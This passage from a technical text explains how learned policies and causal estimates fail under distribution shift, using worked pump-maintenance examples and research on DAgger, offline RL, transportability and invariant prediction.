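4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

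The training data then include the policy's own mistakes and the right way to recover from them. If the policy's error rate is ε in the situations its own actions lead to, and the expert could recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most u, the total extra cost is at most uεT. With u = 5, the extra cost in the example above is at most 0.5.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track the kart could fall off. Training on more of the expert's laps did not improve the ordinary imitation policy, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never after 15. In a Super Mario game, the ordinary policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no example of getting free.

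DAgger requires an expert who is available throughout training and can name the right action in situations the policy created. This can be difficult for steering, because the expert has to judge the correction without feeling the car move. The policy also has to run while it still performs badly, which is harmless in a game but dangerous on a road. For driving, developers therefore need a simulator, a safety driver or a way for the expert to take over. The type of policy must also be capable of learning the corrections. For example, DAgger cannot help a robot that lacks the sensor it needs to tell two situations apart.

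Current robot policies can still perform well on recorded data but poorly when they control a robot. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) removed the arm's position readings from a policy's inputs. On recorded demonstrations, the reduced policy was about as accurate at each step as the full one, but when it controlled the arm, it completed only 2% of the long tasks. The researchers then restarted the simulation from moments just before the reduced policy's failed grasps. The full policy succeeded from 94% of these moments, so most of the situations were still recoverable, but the reduced policy succeeded from only 6%.

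This result also complicates the advice to remove suspicious inputs. *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models* (2026) describes research suggesting that arm-position readings can become a shortcut that leads policies to neglect the camera, but removing those readings here made control much worse.

A success rate that falls on longer tasks does not by itself show that errors compound. One policy in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* completed the first task in a sequence 93.5% of the time and all five tasks 71.1% of the time. That is close to the 71.5% expected if the five tasks were independent and each had a 93.5% success rate. An error rate that rises after the first mistake is better evidence of compounding. An engineer can test for this by starting the policy slightly off the expert's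 path and checking whether it returns.

### Offline learning and actions missing from the log

Offline reinforcement learning tries to improve on past decisions using only a log of them. Many methods estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After a logged step with reward r that led to situation s′, they move the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where γ gives later rewards slightly less weight and the maximum is over every action a′ available in s′. Some of those actions may never appear in the log, so their values are extrapolations. The maximum favours whichever action the model overestimates most, and the update then passes the overestimate back to earlier situations.

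Random error alone can make a learned decision rule overestimate the value of the action it chooses. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and their estimated values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average. Trying that action would soon show that it is worth 0, but a system limited to logged data can't try it.

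Extrapolation can also be systematically wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's log contains only speeds of 1 to 2 metres per second, and faster trips earned more reward. A model might extend the trend and recommend 4 metres per second. Even on dry pavement, the robot would then need 2.7 metres to stop, far beyond its limit of 1 metre, and no logged trip would provide evidence against the recommendation.

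In a recent comparison, Maes and colleagues trained five methods on the same expert recordings of Push-T. TD-MPC2, which plans using rewards and values predicted by a world model, succeeded 12% of the time, while the other four succeeded 75% to 94% of the time. The researchers suspect that TD-MPC2 chose unfamiliar actions for which its predictions were wrong, but they did not isolate that cause. Three of the four better methods also planned with a learned model, so this kind of planning can succeed when trained only on recorded data.

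The clearest sign is that the policy earns much less reward than predicted when someone runs it. Before running it, an engineer can check how often the policy chooses actions that are rare in the log for similar situations. Penalising or forbidding such actions makes the policy safer but also prevents it from finding a better action that nobody has tried.

### Feedback from deployed decisions

A deployed rule changes the data used to train the next one. Suppose the pump company retrains a risk model every year on the previous year's failures and services every pump with a predicted risk above 15%. The model's inputs include load but not whether each pump was serviced.

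In the first year, the company services the heavily loaded pumps and 12% of them fail. The retrained model puts their risk at 12%, so the company stops servicing them and 30% fail in the second year. The model's estimate then rises to 30%, the company resumes service, and the cycle repeats, even though the pumps themselves never change. A heavily loaded pump costs $18,000 a year with service and $30,000 without it, so the company loses $12,000 per pump every second year.

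More frequent retraining would only speed up the cycle. Estimating the failure rate separately with and without service would end it, but only while the records still include unserviced heavily loaded pumps. The company could leave a few of these pumps, chosen at random, unserviced to keep the 30% figure current. If it has 200 heavily loaded pumps, leaving 5% unserviced would mean ten pumps a year, at an expected cost of $120,000. Ten pumps would give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Where a failure could injure someone, the company might have to rely on older data or engineering tests instead.

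Feedback can also create new shortcuts. De Haan and colleagues note that deployed systems that influence their own later inputs can confuse cause and consequence, just as imitation policies can. For example, a model trained on the company's records might learn that a recent service visit predicts failure, because engineers visit the pumps they are worried about.

An engineer should suspect feedback if estimates change after each new version of the rule but stay stable in a comparison group that the rule does not affect. Checking this requires records of which version made each decision, what it recommended and what staff did.

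### Whether more varied data removes these failures

A common reply is that these failures come from small, narrow datasets and will disappear as training data grow. Some experiments support this. When Xing and colleagues added recordings of a third object from both camera positions, the shortcut disappeared and success in the swapped pairings rose from 20% to 75%. In the mug task, Sobol Mark and colleagues found that adding demonstrations at first made the policy with a full history worse, but with enough of them it matched the policy using key moments.

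Training on varied misleading cues can help even with cues that were not in the training data. Yang and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images with many kinds of misleading cue and tested it on other kinds. Its accuracy on these rose from 35% to 78%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81% to 67%. Adding ordinary questions to the training made both the gain and the loss smaller, with accuracy of 65% on the misleading questions and 74% on the ordinary ones.

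More variety can also make a shortcut stronger. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, so the task could still be identified from the position. One policy's success in new pairings of task and position fell to zero. The third object had helped because it appeared from both camera positions, which broke the link between camera and task. Such links remained in Open X-Embodiment's million recordings because each project had mostly recorded its own tasks in its own surroundings.

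For the other failures, developers need data that ordinary collection rarely produces. More laps by a good driver seldom show how to recover from a skid, and a longer log of the same decisions still lacks the actions nobody took. Someone has to let the learner make mistakes in a safe place, try the missing actions, or leave a few pumps unserviced. Each of these has drawbacks that collecting more of the usual data does not.

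## Carrying a causal estimate to a new setting

Running an experiment in every new plant would be slow and expensive. The alternative is to transport an estimate, which means carrying it from one setting to another under stated assumptions. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, remark that researchers readily list threats to this kind of generalisation but rarely state the assumptions that would justify it. Their paper gives a way to write those assumptions down and work out what follows.

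### Why a correct estimate can be wrong elsewhere

Suppose plant 1 runs a perfect randomised trial and finds that servicing every pump lowers the failure rate by 4.4 percentage points. That figure is right for plant 1, but it could be wrong for plant 2 for several reasons:

- Plant 2 has a different mix of a known effect modifier. More of its pumps carry a heavy load, and those pumps gain more from service.
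- The plants differ in an effect modifier that nobody measured. For example, plant 2 might pump an abrasive fluid that quickly wears out new seals.
- Some of plant 2's pumps have no counterpart in the trial, such as pumps under a load that plant 1 never used.
- "Service" is a different action in plant 2. One crew might replace the seals while another only inspects them. Crews may also work more carefully when they know they are in a trial, a possibility that *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial* (2019) excludes by assumption.
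- Pumps in plant 2 affect one another. If two pumps share a pipe, the failure of one can overload the other.

Confounding is a separate problem because it makes the estimate wrong even in plant 1. In plant 1's ordinary records, the failure rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for serviced pumps than for unserviced ones, because engineers mostly serviced the heavily loaded pumps. Applying that comparison to plant 2 would carry over the error. A randomised trial in plant 1 removes the confounding but does not account for differences between the plants.

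*Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) lists five conditions that together allow a trial's result to be extended to a target population. Some are needed to estimate the effect within the trial, and the others to carry that estimate to the target population.

| Condition | What it means for the pumps | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | "Service" is the same action in the trial and outside it | Both the original estimate and its transport |
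| Exchangeability within the trial | At equal load, serviced and unserviced pumps were otherwise comparable | The original estimate |
| Positivity of treatment | At every load, the trial had a chance of servicing a pump and of leaving it alone | The original estimate |
| Generalisability | At equal load, pumps in both plants have the same average outcome under each action | Transport |
| Positivity of participation | Every load found in plant 2 also occurs in the trial | Transport |

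Generalisability is usually the hardest condition to defend. *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) describes it as often strong and untestable, so researchers have to use subject knowledge to judge whether it holds. Even a trial of a million pumps in plant 1 would not show how pumps respond in plant 2.

The conditions also leave out interactions between pumps. Suppose plant 2's heavily loaded pumps work in pairs, and servicing one cuts its own failure rate by 18 points, from 30% to 12%, and its partner's by 3, to 27%. An engineer who serviced one pump in each pair and compared the two would estimate a gain of 15 points, but servicing both would cut each pump's rate by 21 points, to 9%. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference*, call these the direct effect (18), the spillover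 effect (3) and the total effect (21), and show when all of them can carry over to a new network. Their method requires a map of the connections in the new setting. It also assumes that a summary of the neighbours' treatment, such as whether a low, medium or high share of them received it, captures everything relevant about that treatment. If every pump in plant 1 ran alone, a trial there would provide no data on spillover.

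### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. For the pumps, load affects both service and failure, and service affects failure. Pearl and Bareinboim turn this into a selection diagram by adding a square, labelled S, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. A variable's mechanism is the process that determines its value from its causes. Leaving out an S arrow therefore assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same in both settings. An engineer who knew nothing about plant 2 would have to draw an S arrow to every variable, and then nothing learned in plant 1 would carry over.

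If the plants differ only in how many pumps carry a heavy load, S points to load and nowhere else. Write P for plant 1, P* for plant 2, and do(a) for an intervention that sets the action to a instead of leaving it to its usual causes. The transport formula is

P*(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | do(a), x) P*(x),

where the sum is over the values of x, here the two loads. It follows in two steps:

1. The outcome in plant 2 is an average over its loads: P*(y | do(a)) = Σ P*(y | do(a), x) P*(x). This step requires that service does not change a pump's load.
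2. At a given load, the outcome of the action is the same in both plants, so P(y | do(a), x) can replace P*(y | do(a), x). This step requires that the difference between the plants affects failure only through load, once someone has set the action.

The formula combines experimental results from plant 1 with a count of loads in plant 2. How plant 2 chose which pumps to service in the past does not matter, because do(a) overrides that choice. The formula gives a gain of 11.2 points for servicing every pump in plant 2, the same as before and above the break-even gain of 6.

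Suppose plant 2 pumps an abrasive fluid that cuts the benefit for heavily loaded pumps from 18 points to 4. The true gain is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8 points. The manager expects to save $5,200 per pump by servicing all of them but instead loses $3,200 per pump. Servicing only the heavily loaded pumps still loses $2,000 per pump serviced. The trial and the arithmetic were correct, but the selection diagram lacked an arrow from S to failure.

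Measuring the fluid might solve the problem. If plant 1 recorded it, and some of plant 1's heavily loaded pumps handled abrasive fluid, x could include both load and fluid, and the formula would work again. If no pump in plant 1 handled abrasive fluid, the trial has no relevant data. An analyst who lacks overlap can restrict the claim to the pumps that have counterparts. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) offers a compromise in which the analyst changes only some characteristics of the target population. For instance, the analyst could match plant 2's mix of pump ages exactly but assume milder loads. The estimate would then describe a somewhat different plant, and the analyst should say so.

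For more complicated diagrams, Pearl and Bareinboim use the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. They look for an expression in which every term either comes from experiments in the old setting or requires only observation in the new one. If the rules cannot produce such an expression for a causal effect, no other method can transport that effect without further assumptions.

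### Proxies and consequences of the action

The choice of x also matters. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the results of a trial in Los Angeles to New York. The effect depends on age, which neither city recorded. Both recorded language skill, which varies with age but doesn't influence the treatment or the outcome. The typical skill level differs between the cities.

New Yorkers might learn the language younger, with the same ages in both cities. The Los Angeles result would then apply unchanged, and adjusting for skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are instead older, people with equal language skill would still differ in age between the cities, and adjusting for skill would not fully correct the estimate. The recorded data fit both explanations, so choosing the right calculation requires knowing why skill levels differ.

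A variable that the action itself changes needs a different formula. Suppose service works by reducing vibration. Heavily loaded pumps fail 10% of the time if they run smoothly and 30% of the time if they vibrate. Without service, they all vibrate. In plant 1, service leaves 90% of them running smoothly, which again gives a failure rate of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%. In plant 2, a less experienced crew gets only 60% running smoothly.

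Here, S points to vibration. Writing z for vibration, the formula for heavily loaded pumps becomes

P*(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | do(a), z) P*(z | a).

The predicted failure rate after service in plant 2 is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%, so the benefit falls from 18 points to 12. Servicing every pump would still be worthwhile, with a gain of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 12 = 7.6 points. Plant 2 can therefore adjust the estimate for its weaker service by measuring vibration, without waiting a year for failures. This works only if nothing else influences both service and vibration among these pumps, and if vibration leads to failure in the same way in both plants. An abrasive fluid that damaged smoothly running pumps would violate the second condition.

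### Three ways to estimate the transported effect

The transport formula is easy to calculate by hand with two load categories, but with dozens of sensor readings, most combinations occur once or never, so analysts need statistical models. *Generalizing causal inferences from individuals in randomized trials to all trial-eligible individuals* (2017) distinguishes three types of estimator.

An outcome model predicts each pump's failure rate with and without service. The analyst fits the model to data from the trial in plant 1, applies it to every pump in plant 2 and averages the predicted reductions in failure rate. If the model is wrong at loads that are common in plant 2, the estimate will be wrong too.

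Weighting uses the trial's actual outcomes instead of predictions. The analyst starts with the importance weights described earlier, 3 for each heavily loaded pump from plant 1 and 0.5 for each lightly loaded one. The analyst then divides each weight by the probability of the action that pump received, so that serviced and unserviced pumps each represent the whole plant.

A doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model's prediction and corrects it using the weighted average of the model's errors in the trial. Suppose the outcome model ignores load and predicts a failure rate of 5.6% for every serviced pump and 10% for every unserviced one, so its predicted gain in plant 2 is 4.4 points. For unserviced pumps, the predicted failure rate is 20 points too low under heavy loads and 5 points too high under light ones. Weighted by plant 2's proportions, it is too low by an average of 0.6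 × 20 − 0.4 × 5 = 10 points. For serviced pumps, it is too low by an average of 0.6 × 6.4 − 0.4 × 1.6 = 3.2 points. The corrected gain is 4.4 + 10 − 3.2 = 11.2 points, which is correct despite the outcome model's large errors.

If the outcome model is right, its errors average zero at every load, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate either. If both the model and the weights are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. For example, it would stay at 4.4 with equal weights and the model that ignores load.

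*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) considers such combined methods the most promising for applied work. Their estimates are approximately right if either the outcome model or the model used for weighting is approximately right, and they are often more precise than weighting alone, even with an imperfect outcome model. But "doubly robust" refers only to errors in these two models. For example, if plant 2 pumps the abrasive fluid, all three methods still give 11.2 points.

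### How far adjustment closes the gap between real sites

Adjustment often leaves much of the difference between real sites unexplained. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested this on data from two large replication projects, the Pipeline project and Many Labs 1, in which research groups around the world independently ran the same experiments on people. The data cover 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites.

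For each hypothesis, the researchers paired every site with every other, treating one as the source and the other as the target. They used the full results from the source but only the participants' characteristics, such as age, from the target. From these they calculated a 95% prediction interval for the target's result, then checked whether the actual result fell inside it. If differences in the recorded characteristics explained the differences in results between sites, about 95% of the intervals should have contained the target's result.

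Fewer did with either a doubly robust adjustment or entropy balancing, which chooses weights to make the two groups' characteristics match on average. Adjustment did not reliably bring the estimates closer to the target's result either. Jin and colleagues note that other recent studies of real shifts also found that adjusting for recorded characteristics explained only a small part of the discrepancy. The research groups in both projects were trying to follow identical procedures, so there is little reason to expect adjustment to work better between two factories with different crews and suppliers.

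Jin and colleagues also asked whether the differences that researchers can see indicate the size of those they cannot. They split the difference between two sites' results into a part explained by the mix of participants and a remainder, which is the conditional shift. In its original units, the remainder was usually the larger part. They then standardised both kinds of shift. For the remainder, they divided by s, the standard deviation of the source data left over after accounting for participants' characteristics. For the visible shift, they expressed the difference in each characteristic's average in standard deviations and took the root mean square, t. On these scales, the hidden shift was smaller than the visible one most of the time. This suggests a prediction interval of

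adjusted estimate ± t × s.

In both projects, such intervals contained the target's result at a high rate and were shorter than intervals designed for the worst possible shift of a given size. When Jin and colleagues instead estimated the ratio of hidden to visible shift from other hypotheses tested at the same sites, the intervals became much shorter and their coverage was close to 95%. A company that has already moved several decisions between the same plants could try estimating this ratio from those earlier moves.

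In the pump case, the simple interval is too wide to inform the decision. The share of heavily loaded pumps rises from 20% in plant 1 to 60% in plant 2, a difference of one standard deviation, so t = 1. If plant 1's trial serviced half its pumps at random, s is about 55 points, and the interval is 11.2 ± 55 points. If only 22% of plant 2's pumps carried a heavy load, t would be 0.05 and the interval would be 4.7 ± 2.8 points.

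A narrow interval can also be badly wrong. If plant 2 had the same mix of loads as plant 1 but pumped the abrasive fluid, t and the interval's width would both be 0, but the true gain would fall from 4.4 points to 1.6. Jin and colleagues explain the pattern in their data with a model in which many small, random disturbances affect visible and hidden variables alike. They limit their conclusions to shifts of this kind that involve no deliberate changes and stay within the range of the source data. A new fluid is a single large change in one mechanism, so their result does not imply that its effect would be small.

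### Bounds when there is no single answer

Sometimes the data and the selection diagram are compatible with a range of effects in the new setting. Partial transportability means finding the limits of that range. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, define it as finding a guaranteed upper limit for a quantity in the target, across every causal model that fits both the source data and the diagram. The same calculation on the quantity's negative gives a lower limit. More source data cannot remove this uncertainty, because the models differ only in the target.

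When variables have only a few possible values, the analyst starts by listing every way a unit could respond. A pump can respond to service in four ways: it fails either way, survives either way, fails only without service, or fails only with service. The analyst then finds the mixtures of these four types that fit everything known and picks out those with the largest and smallest benefit. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues use neural networks to search for such a limit.

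Suppose plant 2 has never serviced a pump early, and 30% of its heavily loaded pumps fail. Its records then contain no data on how often pumps fail after early service. Suppose also that the 1-point benefit for lightly loaded pumps still holds. The bounds then depend on what else the engineers are willing to assume.

| Assumption about heavily loaded pumps in plant 2 | Their benefit (points) | Gain from servicing every pump (points) |
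|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | −70 to 30 | −41.6 to 18.4 |
| Service never causes a failure | 0 to 30 | 0.4 to 18.4 |
| Service keeps between half and all of its benefit in plant 1 | 9 to 18 | 5.8 to 11.2 |

The last row establishes that servicing the heavily loaded pumps is worthwhile, because their benefit is at least 9 points and the break-even gain is 6. It doesn't establish whether servicing every pump beats servicing none, because its range includes 6. Bounds can therefore be enough to make a decision even when the estimate remains uncertain, but they are only as reliable as their assumptions. If the fluid cut the benefit to 4 points, the assumption in the last row would be false and the bounds would exclude the true value.

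Low error in several source settings does not bound the error in the target. In an example constructed by Jalaldoust and colleagues, a classifier was wrong 1% and 4% of the time in two source settings and 49% of the time in the target. They also use bounds on target error to search for the predictor with the best worst-case performance.

### Causal models in changed engineering systems

Cloud services are a hard test for causal models because engineers need the models most when something abnormal is happening. One slow component can slow many others, and engineers have to find where the problem started. Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions*, studied models fitted to data from mostly normal operation. During an incident, components reach values outside the range of those data, which is the same lack of overlap as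 in a trial with no heavily loaded pumps.

An invented example shows how this misleads a diagnosis. A payment component normally takes 10 to 20 milliseconds, and a web page takes 5 milliseconds longer than the payment. A linear model fits these data well. During an incident, the payment takes 100 milliseconds, requests pile up and the page takes 300 milliseconds. The model predicts only 105, so a standard counterfactual calculation attributes the other 195 to unknown conditions during the incident. It keeps those conditions fixed and resets the payment to 15 milliseconds. The predicted page time is then 15 + 5 + 195 = 215 milliseconds, which is still far too slow, so the payment component seems not to be the cause.

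Nagalapatti and colleagues propose "in-distribution interventions" (IDI). The method first uses the causal diagram to find components that behave abnormally while their direct causes behave normally. It then resets each candidate to a usual value and draws the unknown conditions from normal operation instead of inferring them from the incident. In the example, IDI predicts a page time of about 20 milliseconds and correctly identifies the payment component as the cause.

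The test used PetShop, a benchmark from a cloud application with known connections between components. The scores below measure how often the right cause was ranked first in three types of slowdown, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Low latency | High latency | Temporal latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDI | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| IDI with counterfactuals instead | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Counterfactual attribution over all components | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
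| Traversal (diagram only) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The first two rows use the same list of candidates, so the difference between them comes from using the fitted equations outside their range. Traversal looks for an abnormal component with normal causes and uses no fitted equations. It did almost as well as IDI, so on this benchmark most of the success came from the diagram, and the equations added little even when used carefully.

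Counterfactual attribution worked well when the fitted equations also held outside the training range. In simulated systems with linear relations and one root cause, it and IDI both scored 1.00. In one type of non-linear system, IDI still scored 1.00 but counterfactual attribution scored 0.30. However, IDI can miss a cause when two causes lie on the same path to the slow component. Its error also levels off at the normal variation in the unknown conditions, whereas counterfactual estimates converge to the truth with enough data and a correct type of model.

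A robot can instead keep the causal diagram and re-estimate its probabilities in the new setting. Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026), in *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, learned a diagram in a simulated conference venue. The diagram shows time and place affecting crowding, crowding and obstacles affecting the robot's speed, and speed affecting battery use. They collected two minutes of real data in each of two scenarios with 20 volunteers and re-estimated the probabilities. The robot took longer routes around the crowds and reached every waypoint. A shortest-path planner reached 3 of 9 waypoints in one task and 2 of 6 in the other.

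The real-world test involved few runs. The shortest-path planner had no forecast of crowds, so the comparison does not separate the value of the causal diagram from that of knowing where people gather. Two minutes of data also cannot cover situations that did not occur in that time. Castri and colleagues state that the diagram itself would need relearning if people began to obstruct the robot deliberately or if an unmodelled factor, such as battery temperature, became important.

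### Checks before using a transported estimate

Several checks require conversation and counting more than statistics:

1. Look for confounding in the original estimate, since transport cannot repair it.
2. Ask people who work in the new setting what could make the same action less effective there, and add an S arrow for each plausible answer. A question about fluids to plant 2's operators would probably have been enough.
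3. For each kind of unit in the new setting, count how many similar units in the original data received the action and how many did not.
4. Compare the written procedures for the action, and find out whether units share equipment or workload.

The next check is to vary the mix of effect modifiers. *From Subgroups to Population Composition* (2026) recommends recalculating the effect over a range of mixes, for example in steps of 20%. For the pumps, this gives:

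| Share of heavily loaded pumps | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from servicing every pump (points) | 1.0 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 14.6 | 18.0 |

The gain exceeds 6 points when more than about 29% of the pumps carry a heavy load. At Plant 2 the share is 60%, so a moderate counting error would not change the decision.

An analyst can do the same for unmeasured differences by asking how large a difference would have to be to reverse the decision. With 60% of pumps under a heavy load, servicing every pump stops being worthwhile if the benefit for the heavily loaded pumps falls below 9.3 points, about half its value in plant 1. Engineers can then discuss whether anything in plant 2 could plausibly halve the benefit, which is easier than deciding whether the plants are "similar enough".

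If the answer is uncertain, a small trial in the new setting is the most direct check. Servicing 100 heavily loaded pumps and leaving 100 alone would estimate the benefit with a standard error of about 6 points. That would usually be enough to distinguish a benefit of 18 points from one of 4, but not 4 from the break-even 6. If service works as well as in plant 1, leaving those 100 pumps alone would cost an expected $1.2 million. Plant 2 could start by opening a few serviced pumps after a month, because unusual wear on the new seals would be visible long before a difference in failure rates.

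## Choosing between causal inputs and all available inputs

A pump's records might include its load, age, temperature, noise and number of engineer visits. Some of these inputs influence whether the pump fails, while others only accompany failure or result from wear that has already begun. A rule that uses only causes gives up useful information, but a rule that uses every input may rely on a relationship that doesn't hold at another plant. In theory, using only causes is better when conditions may change severely, but in a large comparison on real tabular data, using every input worked better.

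### The case for causal inputs

Suppose that, apart from random noise, the same mechanism determines the outcome Y from its direct causes in every plant, even when the causes take very different values. A model that has learned this mechanism has the same average error in every plant. A model that also uses other inputs may do better in the plants it was trained on, but some intervention on those inputs would make its errors arbitrarily large. The causal model therefore has the lowest worst-case error under arbitrary interventions on the inputs.

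In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) set out the conditions for this result. The inputs must include every direct cause of Y, the mechanism must not change, and the new setting must differ from the old one only through interventions on the inputs. They add that other models can have much lower error when the interventions are mild.

A small example, adapted from Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, shows how the choice depends on the size of the change. Let y be a pump's wear, x its load and r a gauge reading that predicts wear without causing it:

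y = x + s·r + noise.

The load x, the reading r and the noise are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The strength of the link between the reading and wear, s, equals 1 in the training data. With enough data, a model that uses both inputs learns to predict x + r, so its average squared error in a new plant is (s − 1)² + 1. A model that uses only x has an average squared error of s² + 1.

| Strength of the link (s) | Error with both inputs | Error with x alone |
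|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

Using both inputs is better until s falls below 0.5. The engineer could also give r a smaller weight c, for an error of (s − c)² + 1. If s is certain to stay between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.5 has a worst-case error of 1.25, compared with 2 for either full weight or no weight. If s could change more and fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the weight with the smallest worst-case error is 0, which means dropping r.

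### Finding stable relations in several environments

Engineers often don't know which inputs are causes. Several methods meant to identify causes use data from different environments, such as plants, hospitals or years, and search for relations that stay the same in all of them.

Invariant causal prediction tests subsets of the inputs. Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, describe a version of it with these steps:

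1. Choose a subset of the inputs, pool the data from all environments and fit a model of the outcome.
2. Compare the model's errors between environments, and reject the subset if they differ by more than chance would explain.
3. Repeat this for every subset, including the empty one.
4. Keep only the inputs that appear in every subset that passed.

Suppose load causes pumps to fail and also makes them run hot. One plant has a hot climate and the other has more heavily loaded pumps. A model that uses only temperature predicts too many failures in the hot plant, so the method rejects it. The method also rejects a model with no inputs, because the plants have different failure rates. It accepts load alone and load with temperature. Load is the only input in both accepted sets, so the method selects it.

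If this procedure's assumptions hold and its tests have a 5% error rate, the chance that it selects any non-causal input is at most about 5% in large samples. The environments must differ enough to expose unstable relations, and they must not act directly on the outcome. The procedure is cautious and often selects nothing. If the plants are too similar, even the empty subset passes. If load and temperature rise and fall together in both plants, each passes as a subset on its own, and the two subsets have no input in common. The search is also slow, since 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets.

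Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns a transformation of the inputs instead of choosing among them, which suits images, where no single pixel is a cause. A final predictor then uses the transformed inputs. IRM selects the transformation with the lowest total error, on the condition that the same final predictor is the best possible in every training environment. Suppose s is 1 in one plant and 0.5 in another. The best weight on r differs between the plants, so only a transformation that discards r meets the condition.

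With too few environments, IRM can keep unstable inputs. Suppose two gauge readings, r₁ and r₂, have strengths of 1 and 0.5 in the first plant and 0.5 and 1 in the second. The combined signal x + 0.75(r₁ + r₂) meets IRM's condition because rescaling it would not improve its predictions in either plant. Its error is 1.125 in both plants, compared with 2.25 for x alone, so IRM selects it. Ordinary training on the pooled data would give the same weights. If both strengths then changed to −1, the error would be 7.125, compared with 3 for x alone. A third training plant with strengths of 0.5 and 0.5 would have made this signal fail IRM's condition.

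Risk extrapolation (V-REx), a related method, penalises differences in error between environments, but it can fail even when only one reading is unstable. If s is 1 in one plant and 0.5 in another, a weight of 0.75 on r gives an error of 1.06 in both, so the penalty is zero. The causal model has errors of 2 and 1.25, so a strong penalty would push training away from it. In a plant where s = −1, the weight of 0.75 would give an error of 4.06. Equal errors in the training environments do not prove that a model relies only on causes.

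Anchor regression is a compromise between using all inputs and using only causal ones. The anchor is a variable that marks the source of the shift, such as the plant. For each candidate model, the method splits the errors into a part that the anchor predicts (here, the average error in each plant) and a remainder. It multiplies the square of the first part by a number γ, adds the square of the remainder and chooses the model with the smallest total. With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, it approaches instrumental variables regression, which uses only the variation in the inputs that comes from the anchor.

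Suppose model A has average errors of +1 and −1 in two plants and a remaining error variance of 1, while model B has no average error in either plant but a remaining variance of 2.5. Ordinary least squares selects A, with a total of 2 against 2.5. With γ = 2, A's total rises to 3 and the method selects B. A larger γ protects against larger shifts, but only in the same directions as the shifts between the training environments. A larger γ would not help with the gauge reading, because x and r average 0 in every plant. The average error is therefore 0 whatever s is, and increasing γ does not reduce the weight on r. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) extends the method from linear models to decision trees, to predict adverse events in hospitals that may differ from those in the training data.

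A hidden confounder can make several of these methods fail at once. Reddy and colleagues simulated data in which the outcome rises with the input inside each environment, but a hidden variable shifts between environments so that the pooled data show the opposite trend. Ordinary regression, IRM and V-REx all learned the wrong direction. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean and spread of its input, corrected this. Adding a measured variable that did not cause the outcome but carried information about the hidden variable improved predictions further.

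### Invariant policies and the warfarin study

Decision rules add a complication because past actions also depended on the inputs. For example, doctors might choose between two drugs when a hidden genetic trait determines which one works. A high level of some blood marker usually means that a patient has the trait in the training hospitals, but that the patient lacks it in another hospital. A policy that uses the marker would then give most patients there the wrong drug.

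Saengkyongam and colleagues look for inputs whose relation to the reward stays the same in every environment. They cannot test this directly on the records because, if the old policy used the marker, its choices can make rewards differ between hospitals even among patients who are alike in every other input. They therefore resample the records to imitate a policy that uses only the inputs under test. For each subset of inputs that passes, they learn the best policy, then keep the policy with the highest estimated reward.

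Under the assumptions of Saengkyongam and colleagues, the resulting policy does at least as well in every environment as always choosing the same action. It also has the best worst-case reward, provided the possible environments include ones where the unstable inputs carry no information about the hidden variables. Every environment must contain the full range of inputs, so the method does not handle a load that nobody has tried. They also prove that if no relevant variable is hidden, ordinary training on all the inputs is enough.

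The researchers tested the method on records of about 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies widely between patients. The policy chose a low, medium or high dose. The patients came from 21 research groups on four continents, but the records did not name the continents, so the researchers sorted the groups into four clusters by racial composition. They trained on three clusters and tested on the fourth, holding out each cluster in turn. The invariant policy did about as well as policies trained on all the inputs or on the most predictive ones.

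The researchers then altered the data by removing two genetic factors and adding an artificial input whose relation to those factors changed between clusters. The invariant policy now beat both alternatives in most test clusters. In one cluster it failed to exclude the artificial input, possibly because the other three clusters did not differ enough to reveal the problem. The study therefore shows that the method can work when its target problem is present, and that restricting the inputs did no harm when the problem was absent. It does not show that real differences between continents create the problem.

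Invariant causal prediction may reveal little. On the same records, a version adapted to past decisions selected no inputs. The researchers could conclude only that at least one of race and VKORC1, a gene that affects the response to warfarin, was a direct or indirect cause of the reward.

### The 16-task comparison

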